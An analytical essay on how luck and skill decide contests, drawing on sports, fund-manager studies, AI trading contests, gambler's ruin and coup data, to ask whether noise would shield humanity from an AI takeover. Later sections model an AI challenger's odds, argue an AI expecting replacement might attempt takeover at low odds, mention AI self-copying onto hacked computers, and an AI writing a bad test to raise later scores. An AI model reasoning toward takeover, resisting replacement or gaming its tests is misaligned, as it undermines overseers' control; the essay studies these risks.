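Gould's explanation is that players and managers gradually learned the best ways to pitch, field and bat. Willie Keeler could hit .432 in 1897 partly because fielders hadn't yet worked out where to stand. According to the Star Tribune (1996), the overall batting average stayed near .260 because pitchers and fielders improved along with the hitters.

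The narrower range matters because a player needs luck as well as ability to hit .400. Over 500 attempts, luck typically moves a player's average by about 20 points. Someone with a true ability of .370 will reach .400 in about one season in 11, but someone with a true ability of .340 will do so less than once in 300 seasons.

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin applied Gould's idea to business and investing. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he defined the paradox of skill as the tendency for luck to become more important as skill improves, where both affect outcomes. He said this happens because the spread of skill narrows, as teams recruit from the whole world and train everyone better. If every player instead improved by the same amount and luck stayed the same, the gaps between players would not change, and luck would matter no more than before. *Dispersion and Alpha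 Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) gives the example of two tennis players with excellent but identical skill, whose results against each other look random.

### Skill's share of the results

If luck doesn't depend on skill, their variances add:

variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck.

Suppose the standard deviation of skill among competitors is 3 and the standard deviation of luck is 2. The variances are 9 and 4, so skill accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the variance in results. If the spread of skill falls to 1 and luck stays the same, skill accounts for only 1/5, or 20%. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen competitors wins falls from 81% to 65%.

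These percentages describe differences within a group, and they can change greatly when an outsider joins. Take the second group, in which skill has a standard deviation of 1 and luck has one of 2. An AI with a skill 10 units above the group's average would beat an average member 99.98% of the time, if its luck varied as much as theirs. So even if luck explains most of the differences in results between human investors or generals, an AI far more skilled than all of them might still consistently beat them.

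But suppose a rival has an AI that is only half a unit behind the first one. The leading AI wins just 57% of their contests, although either AI would almost always beat a person. The paradox applies again because the two competitors are close in skill.

The reason people converged also matters. According to the Star Tribune, Gould thought baseball was moving toward the limit of human performance. That limit depends partly on human eyes and muscles, so it needn't apply to a machine.

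### Three reasons a lead can shrink

If the spread of skill stays at 3 and the standard deviation of luck rises from 2 to 6, skill's share in the formula also falls from 69% to 20%. We therefore can't tell from the share alone whether the competitors have become more alike in skill or the contest has become noisier. A lead can also shrink because the better side has reached the best possible performance at the task while the other side is catching up.

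| Why the lead shrinks | Example | What happens | What could restore the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills converge | Rivals copy the leader's methods | Luck decides more contests | A method that rivals can't copy |
| Noise grows | Fog covers a battlefield | The weaker side wins more often | More contests, or a way to see through the fog |
| The task has a ceiling | Both players master tic-tac-toe | Every game is a draw | A harder task |

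However intelligent an AI is, it will only draw with a careful adult at tic-tac-toe. In a noisy contest, by contrast, the weaker side sometimes wins. Mauboussin advises the stronger side to keep a contest simple and the weaker side to complicate it. A weaker side may therefore add noise deliberately, for instance by choosing an unusual tactic whose results neither side can foresee.

### How much does extra strength help?

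A formula named after the economist Gordon Tullock describes how strongly a contest rewards strength. If two sides have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ).

The exponent r is 1 in a raffle, where someone who buys twice as many tickets as the only other player is twice as likely to win. If r is 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. As r grows, the stronger side wins more often.

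| Exponent r | Chance that a side twice as strong wins | Strength needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 1.8 times the rival's |
| 1 | 67% | 19 times the rival's |
| 0.2 | 53% | About 2.5 million times the rival's |

A modest lead nearly guarantees victory when the exponent is 5, but even a team with an enormous lead has a real chance of losing when the exponent is 0.2. If Christiano's 10,000-fold jump in productivity made a team 10,000 times as strong as everyone else combined, the team would win 99.99% of the time with an exponent of 1, but only 86% with an exponent of 0.2.

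We can estimate the exponent for a sport by watching many games between teams of known strength. It is much harder to estimate for a war between great powers, because there have been few such wars and each was fought under different conditions. The exponent may also change during a conflict, so a small difference in strength might hardly matter in a skirmish but decide a long siege.

### Luck that affects both sides

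Suppose two neighboring farmers compete to grow the larger harvest. A dry summer reduces both harvests by about the same amount, so the better farmer still wins. A hailstorm that hits only the better farmer's land can let the other farmer win. Both kinds of weather are unpredictable, but only the hail makes the contest more even.

We can add this distinction to the basic contest model, in which the skill gap is d and each side's luck has a standard deviation of s. If the two sides' luck has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their performances is

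s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ).

The better side therefore wins with probability

Φ(d / (s√(2(1 − ρ)))).

The table shows the results when the skill gap equals the noise, so that d = s.

| Correlation between the two sides' luck | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 70% |
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 99% |

A negative correlation means that one side's bad luck tends to be the other's good luck, as when a storm scatters one of two opposing fleets.

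Although correlation between one bettor's bets makes breadth less valuable, correlation between rivals' results helps the better rival, because their shared luck cancels out when we compare them. Shared luck can still matter if a competitor has to survive as well as win, since a severe enough drought would bankrupt two competing farmers alike.

This complicates the reply that unpredictability limits humans and AI alike. The farmers are equally unable to forecast hail, but it may still fall on only one farm. Even if an AI and its human opponents have the same forecasting horizon, events beyond it may help one side and hurt the other. How much of the AI's lead survives depends on whom the surprises affect, as well as on who can predict them.

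### How often the better team wins

Sports leagues provide good data on luck because the same teams meet many times under the same rules. In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) compared four North American leagues using betting odds on about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016. They converted the odds into probabilities and checked that these agreed with the actual results. They then estimated each team's strength week by week and simulated 1,000 games in each league between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground.

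The table gives the median chance that the better team won, and what it would imply for a best-of-seven series. The last column gives an estimate of how often the strongest team ends the season with the best record, taken from *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), a separate mathematical analysis of the same leagues.

| League | Games per season | Better team wins one game | Better team wins a seven-game series | Strongest team has the best record |
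|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 82 | 67% | 83% | 45% |
| Football (NFL) | 16 | 64% | 78% | 30% |
| Hockey (NHL) | 82 | 57% | 65% | 32% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 162 | 56% | 63% | 31% |

A single baseball game is close to a coin toss. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball's playoff series would have to last about 75 games to favor the best teams as much as basketball's do. Baseball's long season offsets some of this randomness, so its strongest team finishes first about as often as football's, which plays a tenth as many games. Even so, in three of the four leagues they studied, the strongest team finishes first less than a third of the time, because it has to finish ahead of some 30 rivals and one of them is often lucky.

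Lopez and colleagues found that team strengths in basketball were spread 3.6 times as widely as in baseball. But they measured strength by how it changed the odds of winning, so a wider spread could mean that teams differ more in ability, that the game involves less luck, or both.

The leagues also try to keep their teams evenly matched, which may attract more fans. For example, the weakest teams usually get first choice of new players. These figures therefore show how much luck matters when competitors are similar and rules help keep them that way. No comparable rule gives the weakest country first choice of new AI systems.

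### Fund managers with and without skill

Investing resembles the contests in which an AI might try to accumulate money, and it has no rule to help the losers. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 American stock funds from January 1984 to September 2006 to see whether the best funds had done better than luck alone would explain.

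They first estimated each fund's alpha, the return beyond what a passive portfolio with similar risks would have earned. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns to create an imaginary fund with the same ups and downs but no skill. Next, they drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and calculated how well the imaginary funds would have appeared to do, repeating this 10,000 times. Each simulation used the same months for every fund, so a shock that affected many funds at once did so in the simulation too.

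Fama and French found that, before expenses, funds had more very good and very bad results than luck would produce. They estimated that true alpha had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, so only about one fund in six had an alpha above 1.25%. Few funds had enough skill to cover their costs, so an edge over rivals wasn't enough by itself to make a fund worthwhile for its investors.

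The test may have missed some skilled managers. Harvey and Liu (2022) reexamined it in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* and showed that funds with short histories distorted the simulations and made real skill harder to detect. After correcting for this, they found more evidence of skill than Fama and French had, but less than an earlier study that reported many successful funds.

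Luck has a large effect on any one year's results. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* reports an estimate that about 92% of the variation in performance between funds is noise. If the other 8% is lasting skill and each year's luck is independent, averaging a fund's results over n years divides the variance of luck by n. Skill would then explain half the variance in the funds' averages only after about 11.5 years.

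These studies cover professionals who have similar training and can read the same company reports, so we should expect their skills to be close. The narrow range of skill among ordinary funds doesn't prove that nobody can do much better. Mauboussin and Callahan describe Renaissance Technologies' Medallion Fund as perhaps the most successful hedge fund ever, and say it relied on a small edge and a very large number of trades.

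### Did the AI trading contests run long enough?

Several groups have tested AI models by letting them trade in live markets. The best-publicized contest was Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran in the autumn of 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the aim was to test whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance. Six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that all six were given the same prompts and traded for just over two weeks.

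DeepSeek's model gained more than 35% in the opening days, according to Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025). It finished with $10,489, a gain of about 5%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that the winner, Qwen3 Max, finished with $12,231 and the other four models finished with between $4,126 and $5,799.

The contest was much too short to rank the models reliably. An excellent trader might have an edge-to-noise ratio of 1 against the market over a full year. Because the ratio grows with the square root of time, it would be only about 0.22 after 17 days, and the trader would have a 59% chance of being ahead of the market. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 2.7 years.

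The large losses suggest that several models took dangerous risks. But the six models were trading many of the same coins at the same time, so a few price movements could have ruined several of them together. The four models' losses therefore aren't independent pieces of evidence that AI trades badly.

Other live contests were longer, but still too short to separate skill from luck. Prediction Arena lasted eight weeks in 2026, and our excellent trader would still have only about a 65% chance of being ahead after that long. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports a 50-day test in which success in one market didn't carry over to another. The markets may have required different skills, as *LiveTradeBench* suggests, but we would see the same pattern if the successful models had been lucky.

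*When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes more optimistically that AI agents can trade profitably in real time. One of its agents, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made 40.83% on Tesla shares and 3.79% on shares in the drug company BioMarin. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent lost 6.89% on BioMarin. Some combinations of agent, model and share may really work better than others, but we can't tell without seeing whether the successful ones keep succeeding.

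A live market happens only once, so researchers can't rerun a trading contest to see how much the results change. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed past markets instead. It tested six AI models on three periods of American stock trading: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The simulation released each headline only after its original publication time, and some runs disguised the companies and dates so that the models were less likely to recognize them.

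Two runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. A single run therefore couldn't reliably rank most of the models, even after most of a year of trading.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents probably had no useful edge as a group. Wang also compared each of the agents' trades with buying or selling a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th for a trader with no skill. A simple rule that followed price trends made 19.0% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

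The six models were small and mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better, but establishing this from returns alone could take a very long time. The estimate of alpha from one run typically had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent with a true alpha of 1.25% would be better than about five-sixths of the funds that Fama and French studied. With that much noise, it would still need around 130 years of trading before its expected result reached twice its standard error.

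So none of the live contests ran long enough to show which model was the most skillful. They also can't show how large a lead a better AI could have over human traders. A contest that is too noisy to reveal a small lead may still reveal a very large one, as Virtu's record of winning days did.

### A test for a given contest

To judge whether noise will equalize two competitors, we need four quantities:

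1. **The gap, d.** This is the difference between the two sides at the task itself. If the better side is already near the ceiling, use what it can actually achieve, however intelligent it is.
2. **The noise, s.** Run the same competitor several times under the same conditions and take the standard deviation of its results. If that is impossible, check whether past winners kept winning. Mauboussin treats lasting success as a sign of skill and short-lived success as a sign of luck.
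3. **The correlation, ρ.** Ask how far the same surprises would help or hurt both sides.
4. **The number of rounds, N.** Count only rounds with independent luck whose results add up. If one defeat ends the contest, N is 1.

The edge-to-noise ratio for the whole contest is then

d√N / (s√(2(1 − ρ))).

How often the better side wins depends on the skill gap divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two sides' results. If the noise is normally distributed and this ratio is below about 0.25, the better side has less than a 60% chance of winning, and noise has nearly equalized the competitors. If the ratio is above about 1.65, the better side wins at least 95% of the time. In between, luck matters but skill still gives a clear advantage.

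The table applies the test to fund managers, using the estimates above, and to three invented contests involving AI.

| Contest | d/s | ρ | N | Ratio | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good fund manager against an average one, for one year | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 58% |
| The same managers, for 20 years | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Two similar AIs with separate luck | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 56% |
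| Two similar AIs with mostly shared luck | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 67% |
| An AI far above its human opponents | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 99.8% |

The test assumes that the gap stays the same, so we have to repeat it if the weaker side learns or gets better tools. Its accuracy also depends on our estimates, and there are no past AI takeovers from which to measure the noise. Researchers can measure the noise in some steps, such as breaking into a network, by giving the same AI the same task many times, but they would still have to guess how luck at one step affects the next.

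## Whether noise favors defenders of the existing order

Added randomness generally helps whoever would otherwise lose. A weak chess player, for example, has a better chance against a strong one if a coin toss decides the game. So noise protects people from an AI only if the AI would beat them without it.

In any contest over an existing position, the incumbent is the side that keeps its position if nothing changes, and the challenger is the side that must change things to win. In a takeover attempt, humanity is the incumbent and the AI is the challenger. Incumbents usually have a head start, such as control of factories and armies, which the basic contest model leaves out. Suppose the challenger has to outperform the incumbent by a margin m to displace it. If the challenger's lead in skill is d and each side's luck has a standard deviation of s, the challenger wins with probability

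Φ((d − m) / (s√2)).

The table gives the challenger's chance of winning at three levels of noise.

| Noise, s√2 | If its lead is 2 units less than the margin | If its lead is 2 units more than the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 31% | 69% |

An AI could be more skillful than people and still be the underdog if its lead in skill is smaller than their head start. Noise would then help the AI. If its lead is large enough to overcome the head start, noise helps people, but in this model it never raises their chance above 50%. A 31% chance of surviving is much better than 2%, but people would still probably not survive.

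### Twenty steps or twenty attempts

One argument that noise favors the incumbent is that a challenger's plan can require many steps to succeed, while the incumbent needs no plan of its own and survives if any of those steps fails. Suppose the challenger's plan has 20 such steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The whole plan then works with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The same arithmetic counts against the incumbent when a single failure is enough for it to lose. A defender that faces 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, survives all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, which is again about 36%.

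Which picture applies depends on whether the challenger can repair a failed step, and whether a failed attempt ends its chances. Suppose that each failure finishes the challenger with probability c, and that otherwise it can try again. On each try at a step of the plan, the step works with probability 0.95, the challenger is finished with probability 0.05c, or nothing changes. The challenger therefore gets past the step eventually with probability

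0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05c).

The next table applies this to all 20 steps. Under the same assumption, the last column covers a challenger that can make up to 20 separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of success.

| Share of failures that finish the challenger | The 20-step plan works | At least one of up to 20 attempts works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 59% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% | 64% |

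A long plan is fragile only if mistakes are hard to undo. A general who loses his only army belongs in the first row. A company that launches a series of products is closer to the last row, because a product that sells badly seldom bankrupts it.

These figures also assume that the outcome of each step or attempt is independent of the others. A shared cause would help whichever side needs everything to go right. If a single hidden fact decided all 20 steps, the plan would work 95% of the time. The defender would likewise survive 95% of the time if a single hidden fact decided all 20 attempts.

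Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. If the first attack had a 5% chance of success and each failure taught the defender enough to halve the next one's chance, the probability that any attack ever succeeded would stay below 10%, even with unlimited attempts. The challenger may learn from its failures too, which would raise its chances.

An AI that people would certainly shut down after one failure belongs in the first row. But humanity may face more than one AI. If people shut down a system that tried and failed, then build another with similar aims, humanity has to survive every system's one attempt. Whether the danger accumulates depends on what people change after a failure.

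### Gambler's ruin

Reserves matter as well as the number of attempts. In a classic problem called gambler's ruin, two players bet against each other until one of them has everything. Suppose a challenger starts with 10 of the 100 units, and wins each one-unit round with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Let h(i) be its chance of taking everything when it has i units. After the next round it will have either one more unit or one fewer, so

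h(i) = p·h(i + 1) + q·h(i − 1).

Rearranging this gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = (q/p)(h(i) − h(i − 1)).

So each additional unit adds q/p times as much to the challenger's chance as the unit before it did. The chance is 0 with no units and 1 with all 100. Adding up the increments for the first 10 units, as a share of the total for all 100, gives

h(10) = (1 − (q/p)¹⁰) / (1 − (q/p)¹⁰⁰).

If the players instead bet ten units a round, the challenger starts with enough for one bet and the two players together have enough for ten, so the exponents become 1 and 10.

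| Challenger's chance of winning a round | Takes everything, one-unit rounds | Takes everything, ten-unit rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 34% | 12% |
| 55% | 87% | 21% |

A challenger that wins 51% of rounds has a fair chance of surviving its early losses long enough to benefit from its edge if each round is worth one unit, but a single loss at the start ruins it if each round is worth ten. Large swings therefore protect a well-stocked incumbent from a slightly better challenger. They help a slightly worse challenger, raising its chance of winning from 0.9% to about 8%, which is consistent with the rule about underdogs.

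Large swings protect the defender much less against a challenger that is far better. A challenger that starts with a tenth of the units and wins 90% of ten-unit rounds takes everything 89% of the time.

Most of the challenger's risk comes early. In the one-unit game at 51%, a challenger that has reached 50 units goes on to win 88% of the time. But the one-unit game lasts about 1,180 rounds on average, while a game with stakes ten times as high lasts between nine and ten, so an incumbent that is slowly losing may have time to notice, improve or stop playing.

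Kelly's gambler avoided ruin by betting a fixed fraction of his money, which made his bets smaller after each loss. A challenger can do this only if it controls the size of the contests. An AI with a small edge would want many small contests, while its opponents would do better to force a large one early. In the model, reserves only help a side survive rounds, but in practice they usually help it win them too. This would make the challenger's task harder at the start and easier near the end.

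### Half of all coups succeed

There is no record of AI takeovers to test this on, but small groups have often tried to seize countries from within. Powell and Thyne (2011) list coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defining these as illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By this rule the Soviet coup of 1991 failed, because the plotters removed President Gorbachev for only three days.

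Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded. The success rate was similar across the regions with many attempts, ranging from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. A later count from the same data, in *coups and regimes*, has 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9%. These totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming.

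A separate list gives a similar result. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, records 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. The rate falls to 41% if we also count the 281 conspiracies it records as failures, and there must be other conspiracies that nobody recorded. Powell and Thyne leave out mere plots, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

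Recent coup attempts have also had mixed results. AllAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* recounts that soldiers overthrew the presidents of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, but a coup in Benin that December collapsed within a day. In August 2026, soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital before the defense ministry said it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

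Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that a success rate of one-half doesn't show that plotters and governments are evenly matched, because plotters choose when to move. Suppose a colonel values ruling the country at 100, his present life at 50 and being hanged at 0. He should try once his chance of success passes 50%. If plotters everywhere make similar calculations and act as soon as the odds are good enough, about half of them will succeed, however strong their governments are. The odds might reach 50% every few years under a weak government and perhaps once in a century under a strong one, so stronger governments would face fewer attempts.

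This explanation fits the stable overall rate, but it doesn't fit every country. *coups and regimes* lists 13 attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, the probability of all 13 failing would have been about 1 in 8,000. The Venezuelan plotters may have misjudged their odds, or had less to lose than the colonel.

### How plotters win

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts to explain why some succeed and others fail. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do.

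Suppose an army has 100 officers who all want to be on the winning side, and a coup succeeds if at least 51 of them join. With the same officers and the same weapons, the coup succeeds if they all expect it to, because they all join, and fails if they all expect it to fail, because nobody joins. These expectations are fragile because, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is working, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

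Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. The plotters in Benin announced on state television that they had seized control. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, according to the same review, which makes sense if other officers expect a general's orders to prevail. Powell and Thyne recount that the Senegalese prime minister's attempt in 1962 failed because he couldn't win support throughout the military.

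In a coordination game, a small early accident can decide the outcome, such as a transmitter breaking before the announcement. An incumbent's reserves may also be worth less than they appear, because most of its supporters can change sides in an afternoon during a coup, whereas in gambler's ruin it loses its 90 units one bet at a time.

Coups resemble an AI takeover in that a small challenger inside the system confronts an incumbent with far greater resources and may get only one try. The record of coups is good evidence that commanding an army isn't enough to make an incumbent safe. But it is poor evidence about an AI's chances, partly because plotters pick their moment and partly because a coup leader takes over soldiers and officials who are used to obeying whoever holds the office. People might not obey an AI, which would then have to manage without them or persuade them to follow a human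 ally.

A successful coup gives control of one country, which is far less than a decisive strategic advantage. Coup plotters and presidents are also about equally intelligent, so we can't learn from coups what happens when one side is far more capable than the other.

### Whether to try at all

The colonel's calculation applies to any challenger. Suppose a challenger values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and wants to maximize its average result. It should act when its percentage chance of success exceeds the value it puts on its present position. Noise affects this decision in several ways.

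Noise can deter a challenger that is already doing well and dislikes risk. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) cite the political scientist James Fearon's suggestion that easier attacks on land might make the outcomes of wars more variable, and so make cautious leaders less willing to start them.

A challenger with little to lose will react differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to an AI and losing is worth 0. If the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, it may value its present position at only 5, so a 6% chance of winning would be enough to justify an attempt. If noise raised a weak AI's chance from 1% to 10%, people would still be the clear favorites, but the AI would now have a reason to try.

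Uncertainty can also make waiting worthwhile, if waiting brings information. Suppose the colonel thinks his chance is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. If he acts now, his chance is 50%, so the attempt is worth 50, the same as keeping his present life. If he will learn the true figure within a year, he can wait and act only if it is 80%. Half the time he makes an attempt worth 80, and half the time he keeps his present life, worth 50, for an average of 65. Waiting is better unless there is more than about a 23% chance that something ruins him first.

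A patient challenger benefits from waiting only to the extent that it can reduce its uncertainty by learning more. If the uncertainty is irreducible, as in a bet on a fair coin, a year of study does not improve its odds.

### When the two sides misjudge each other

Most conflicts of interest don't end in war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) uses a standard theory of war to ask when humans and AI systems would fail to reach a deal. The theory treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes whatever the fighting hasn't destroyed.

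Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute, and both sides think each has a 50% chance of winning. Each then expects to get 0.5 × 80%, or 40%, of the resources by fighting. Any deal that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. They can reach such a deal even though the war's outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, because they agree about the odds.

Enough overconfidence on both sides can rule out a deal. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of the original value by fighting, and no deal can give both of them that much. If each puts its chance at 60%, each expects 48%, so an equal split still satisfies both.

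Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree about their odds in a war with each other. Tests of AI systems don't show how likely either side is to win, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides might also analyze the same evidence differently, and either might bluff. Many people assume AI will always be docile, so they may put humanity's chance of winning close to 100%.

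These reasons show that the odds would be hard to estimate, but Goldstein acknowledges that both sides might find them equally hard to estimate and still arrive at similar answers. Two sides that know how little they know may each settle on something near 50%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. The danger is that the two sides make confident mistakes in opposite directions. Goldstein therefore recommends better measurement of what AI systems can do, although no measurement could remove the luck from a war.

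Two sides that know the odds exactly can still go to war if the odds are going to change. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance in two years, and a war would leave 80% of what is at stake. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 80%, or 56%. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 56%, which leaves people with at most 44%. The AI could promise to ask for less, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack first, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack before they do.

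A smaller change needn't have this effect. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only to 45%, the AI could later demand 36%, leaving people as much as 64%, which is more than they would expect from fighting now. Goldstein also cites work by Fearon suggesting that rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps in ability may be the most dangerous. For this reason, Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities.

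States have acted on this logic. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. But a reason for preventive war isn't always enough to start one. Eisenhower refused to attack the Soviet Union while it was weaker.

Goldstein's analysis covers only AI with roughly human-level power. An AI that could win a conflict while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain, much as people don't negotiate with ants.

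### What happens as both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defense can also change when both sides increase their investment at the same rate. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, these increases help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In their model of cyberattacks, a system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Since the defender misses a share (N − D)/N of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have

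A(N − D)/N

usable ones. In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of 10 points along a border. It masses its troops at a few of them, up to a limit of one unit per point, while the defender, who doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads its troops evenly. To break through at a point, the attacker must have more than twice as many troops there as the defender.

The table shows what happens when both sides invest equally, with 10 flaws in the cyberattack model.

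| Units invested by each side | Troops that break through | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of investment, the defender can't cover everything, and the attacker gets through the gaps. In the cyberattack model, these gaps depend on chance, because the two sides search for flaws at random and rarely find the same ones. At high levels of investment, the defender covers nearly everything, so chance matters little. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, for instance because they use similar tools.

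In both models, the defender can close any one gap by covering it fully, and with enough investment it can close them all, which a defender against missiles probably can't do. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, then two missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. The ship can't keep adding interceptors until they form a solid wall, because they would get in each other's way. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors therefore doubles the number of missiles that get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to form such a wall around a target, but consider this far from certain.

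In cybersecurity, defenders can reach full coverage sooner if they have fewer flaws to find. If each side can find five flaws, the attacker expects 2.5 usable flaws in a system with 10, but only about 0.8 in a system with six. This supports the NCSC's advice to expose fewer systems to the internet. New software adds flaws, so defenders reach full coverage only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them.

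The models also assume that both sides increase their investment together. If the attacker could find all 10 flaws while the defender still found only five, the attacker would have five usable flaws, twice as many as when both sides found five. An AI that improved much faster than the people defending against it could avoid reaching the point where more investment favors the defense.

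## Rivals who also have AI

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of cyberattacks, an attacker that finds all ten flaws in a system does well against a defender that finds only five. But defenders who knew an AI was attacking them would probably use AI to look for flaws too. A hostile AI may therefore have to outperform people who have AI, which is harder than outperforming people alone.

In the basic contest model, if the skill gap between an AI and unaided people is four times the noise, the AI wins 99.8% of the time. If people's own AI tools close half of that gap, it wins 92% of the time, and if they close three-quarters, it wins 76%.

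### Two companies

Barak and Edelman base their case against an AI takeover on a comparison between two imagined companies. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers. The other is entirely AI, including the chief executive. They argue that the all-AI company would have little advantage, if any.

Their argument relies on the distinction between short-term work, which people can judge on its own merits, and long-term goals, such as taking over the world, which need a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. It runs as follows:

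1. AI's advantage over people is largest in short-term work.
2. People can get that work from AI systems that have no long-term goals.
3. Long-term strategy gains little from extra intelligence, because the distant future is too unpredictable.
4. Therefore an AI with long-term goals would have little advantage over people who use short-term AI.

An AI adviser can also give the human chief executive some help with strategy. It might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain how this would increase the company's market share. But the executive can't check a plan if its only justification is an enormous tree of possible replies, as may be the case when a chess engine sacrifices its queen. Barak and Edelman think such plans are much less useful outside games, because unpredictable events disrupt them.

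They also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive blindly. This is a reason to think an AI would struggle to get the job, not that it would do it badly. Boards might change their minds if companies run by AI kept earning more.

Even if intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term planning, an AI could choose a short plan that depends mostly on technical skill, such as breaking into computers and running copies of itself on them. People would then need AI systems good enough at short-term tasks to stop it.

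One reason to doubt that people with such tools could match a superintelligence, according to AI Impacts, is that people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. For example, an executive may overlook a warning on page 90 of a report for reasons unrelated to chaos. An AI adviser could point out the warning, but the executive would still have to listen.

### Getting the work without the goals

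Barak and Edelman argue that an AI could take over only if, in several key fields, all the powerful AIs had long-term goals. One powerful AI with long-term goals would not be enough, because people could compete with it by using short-term systems if those were powerful too.

People might be able to get short-term systems by extracting them from long-term ones. Barak and Edelman point out that researchers have begun to identify useful parts inside neural networks. They also give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, which later beat programs of AlphaZero's type.

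The chess example only weakly supports extraction. Stockfish's programmers borrowed ideas rather than removing a working part from another system. Barak and Edelman also count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so by their definition AlphaZero had no long-term goal to remove.

The other way is to train AI on short tasks from the start. Suppose an AI that writes code also writes the tests for its own future work. It could deliberately write one bad test, accept a low score for it, and then get high scores on every later task. Barak and Edelman argue that it wouldn't do this if its training rewarded each task separately, because that training wouldn't favor a sacrifice now for a gain later.

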